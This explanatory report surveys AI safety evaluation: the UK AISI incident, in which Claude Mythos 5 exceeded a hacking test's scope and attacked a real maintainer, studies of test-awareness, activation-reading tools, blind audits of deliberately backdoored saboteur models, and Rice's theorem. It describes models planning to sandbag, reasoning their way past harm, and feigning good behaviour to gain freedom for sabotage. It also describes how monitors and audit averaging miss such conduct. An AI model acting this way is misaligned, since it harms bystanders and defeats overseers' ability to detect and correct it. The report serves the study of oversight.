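These models are deliberately simple and don't show that any real system is a saboteur. But current AI systems sometimes reason the way the models assume. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 learned that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that this was really a test of its ethics, and submitted the right ones.

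### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

In July 2026 a model attacked people outside a test while apparently treating them as part of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and it exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI noticed when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures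 in AISI’s incident* (2026).

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". If it honestly believed that they were simulated, it made a factual error, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation:

1. They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code and took the summary it was using to keep track of its work.
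2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Another program invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the same summary to the model and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

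With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test that only asked for its judgement. The gap between its answers and its actions doesn't prove that it was lying, since the questions were separate from the task, and a model that is asked about harm has to consider it. The models in the study often didn't consider harm while attacking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

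Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what three models said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic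 models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

On this explanation, Mythos 5 harmed the maintainer, a bystander, because it was pursuing its assigned task, not because it was hostile. A search for ill will would miss this kind of indifference, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may miss it too. Anthropic found that in a similar incident of its own, one of its monitors would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning described the target as simulated.

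Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July attack was a freak event. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
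| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to succeed. A more skilled model with the same disposition might have gone ahead. Judged by score alone, GPT-5.5 would look as safe as Opus 5.5.

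Better alignment may explain some of the fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models, but AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to it. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs, while the later Claude models did so far more often. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a similar contrast in behaviour in Anthropic's own replays, where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a certain point and three other models did so in 0–13%.

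Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it wouldn't do to an actual person, so Astra's 32% could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because models also mistake real situations for fake ones. The maintainer in July was a real person, and OpenAI has found a model stating in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic that it was in a simulation.

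### Evidence from inside the model

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its written reasoning may not show this, so researchers also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works.

One method is to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested, then run the test again. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to roughly 8%. The true rate without recognition could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed it, or lower, if changing the activations had other effects on the model.

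*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns activations into text. It trains two copies of a model together. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in ordinary language. The second predicts the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the activation represents.

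Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the method detected unspoken test recognition in more than 5% of cases. In most of the evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned being tested. This doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 would have blackmailed a real engineer, since a person of good character may also notice that a situation looks staged and would act the same way if it were real.

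Such methods are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies how models work internally. In December 2026 it announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult, and towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

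Translating activations into text is among the more successful parts of that research, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One reason is that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the first copy isn't penalised for a false detail if the second can still rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

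### Audits with a planted fault

Developers can't easily measure how well their tests find faults in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what faults it has. In a blind audit, one group trains a fault into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit the known errors of reward models, which are programs often used in RLHF to predict how highly people would rate an answer. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal that it was exploiting these errors. Three of the four teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only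 converse with the model, and didn't find it.

That result is encouraging for developers, who have the first kind of access, but less so for customers, who have the second. It comes from one model and four teams, and searching the training data helped considerably because it contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model that anyone can use to test auditing methods, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since found that automated auditors that could read activations as text did better than others at investigating models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the training data.

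*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit that was closer to what Anthropic does before a release. One group trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

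The automated auditor clearly exposed only one of the three alone. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. A harmful act that happens once in several hundred conversations barely changes an average, though it may be the audit's most important finding. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

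In one conversation, a supposed employee pressed an AI saboteur to release another model without permission. The saboteur reasoned that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the rules, found that the employee lacked the authority, and refused. An honest model would also have refused, and only the saboteur's written reasoning revealed its intent.

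These saboteurs had no training in hiding their aims from an auditor. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They leave it to later work to study models that conceal their aims, or that recognise artificial conversations and behave well in them.

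### Rice's theorem

No general procedure can determine from a system's code whether it will ever act against its users. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

Suppose that somebody offers a checker that takes any program and reports whether it will ever harm its user. The argument against it goes like this:

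1. Take any program P and write a new program, Q, that first runs P in isolation, where it can't affect anything. If P finishes, Q deletes the user's files.
2. Q harms its user if and only if P eventually finishes.
3. By applying the checker to Q, we could therefore find out whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can find this out for every program, so the checker can't exist.

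The theorem applies only to a checker that must answer correctly for every program. Engineers can build a checker that is allowed to reply "don't know", and they can write their programs so that it seldom has to. Suppose an agent can send money only through a small payment module, which checks each amount against a $500 limit before sending it. An engineer can prove that no payment above $500 gets through, whatever the rest of the agent does. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a much larger proof of this kind, showing that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says.

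Rice's theorem doesn't cover a language model that gives answers of limited length, because such a model always finishes. An agent with unlimited memory and running time is closer to the programs Rice had in mind. One could in principle check the language model's answer to every prompt, but if a prompt consists of 100 words or word fragments, each chosen from 100,000, there are 10^500 possible prompts, far too many to try. Kovařík and colleagues suggest choosing designs that are easier to evaluate, for example by using formal verification to limit what a system can do.

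A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. "Never sends more than $500" is easy to write down, but "never works against its user" has no agreed formal version, as the competing measures of alignment showed. The proof about the payment module holds even if the agent is trying to sabotage its owner, but the agent could still spend $499 on something the owner never wanted.
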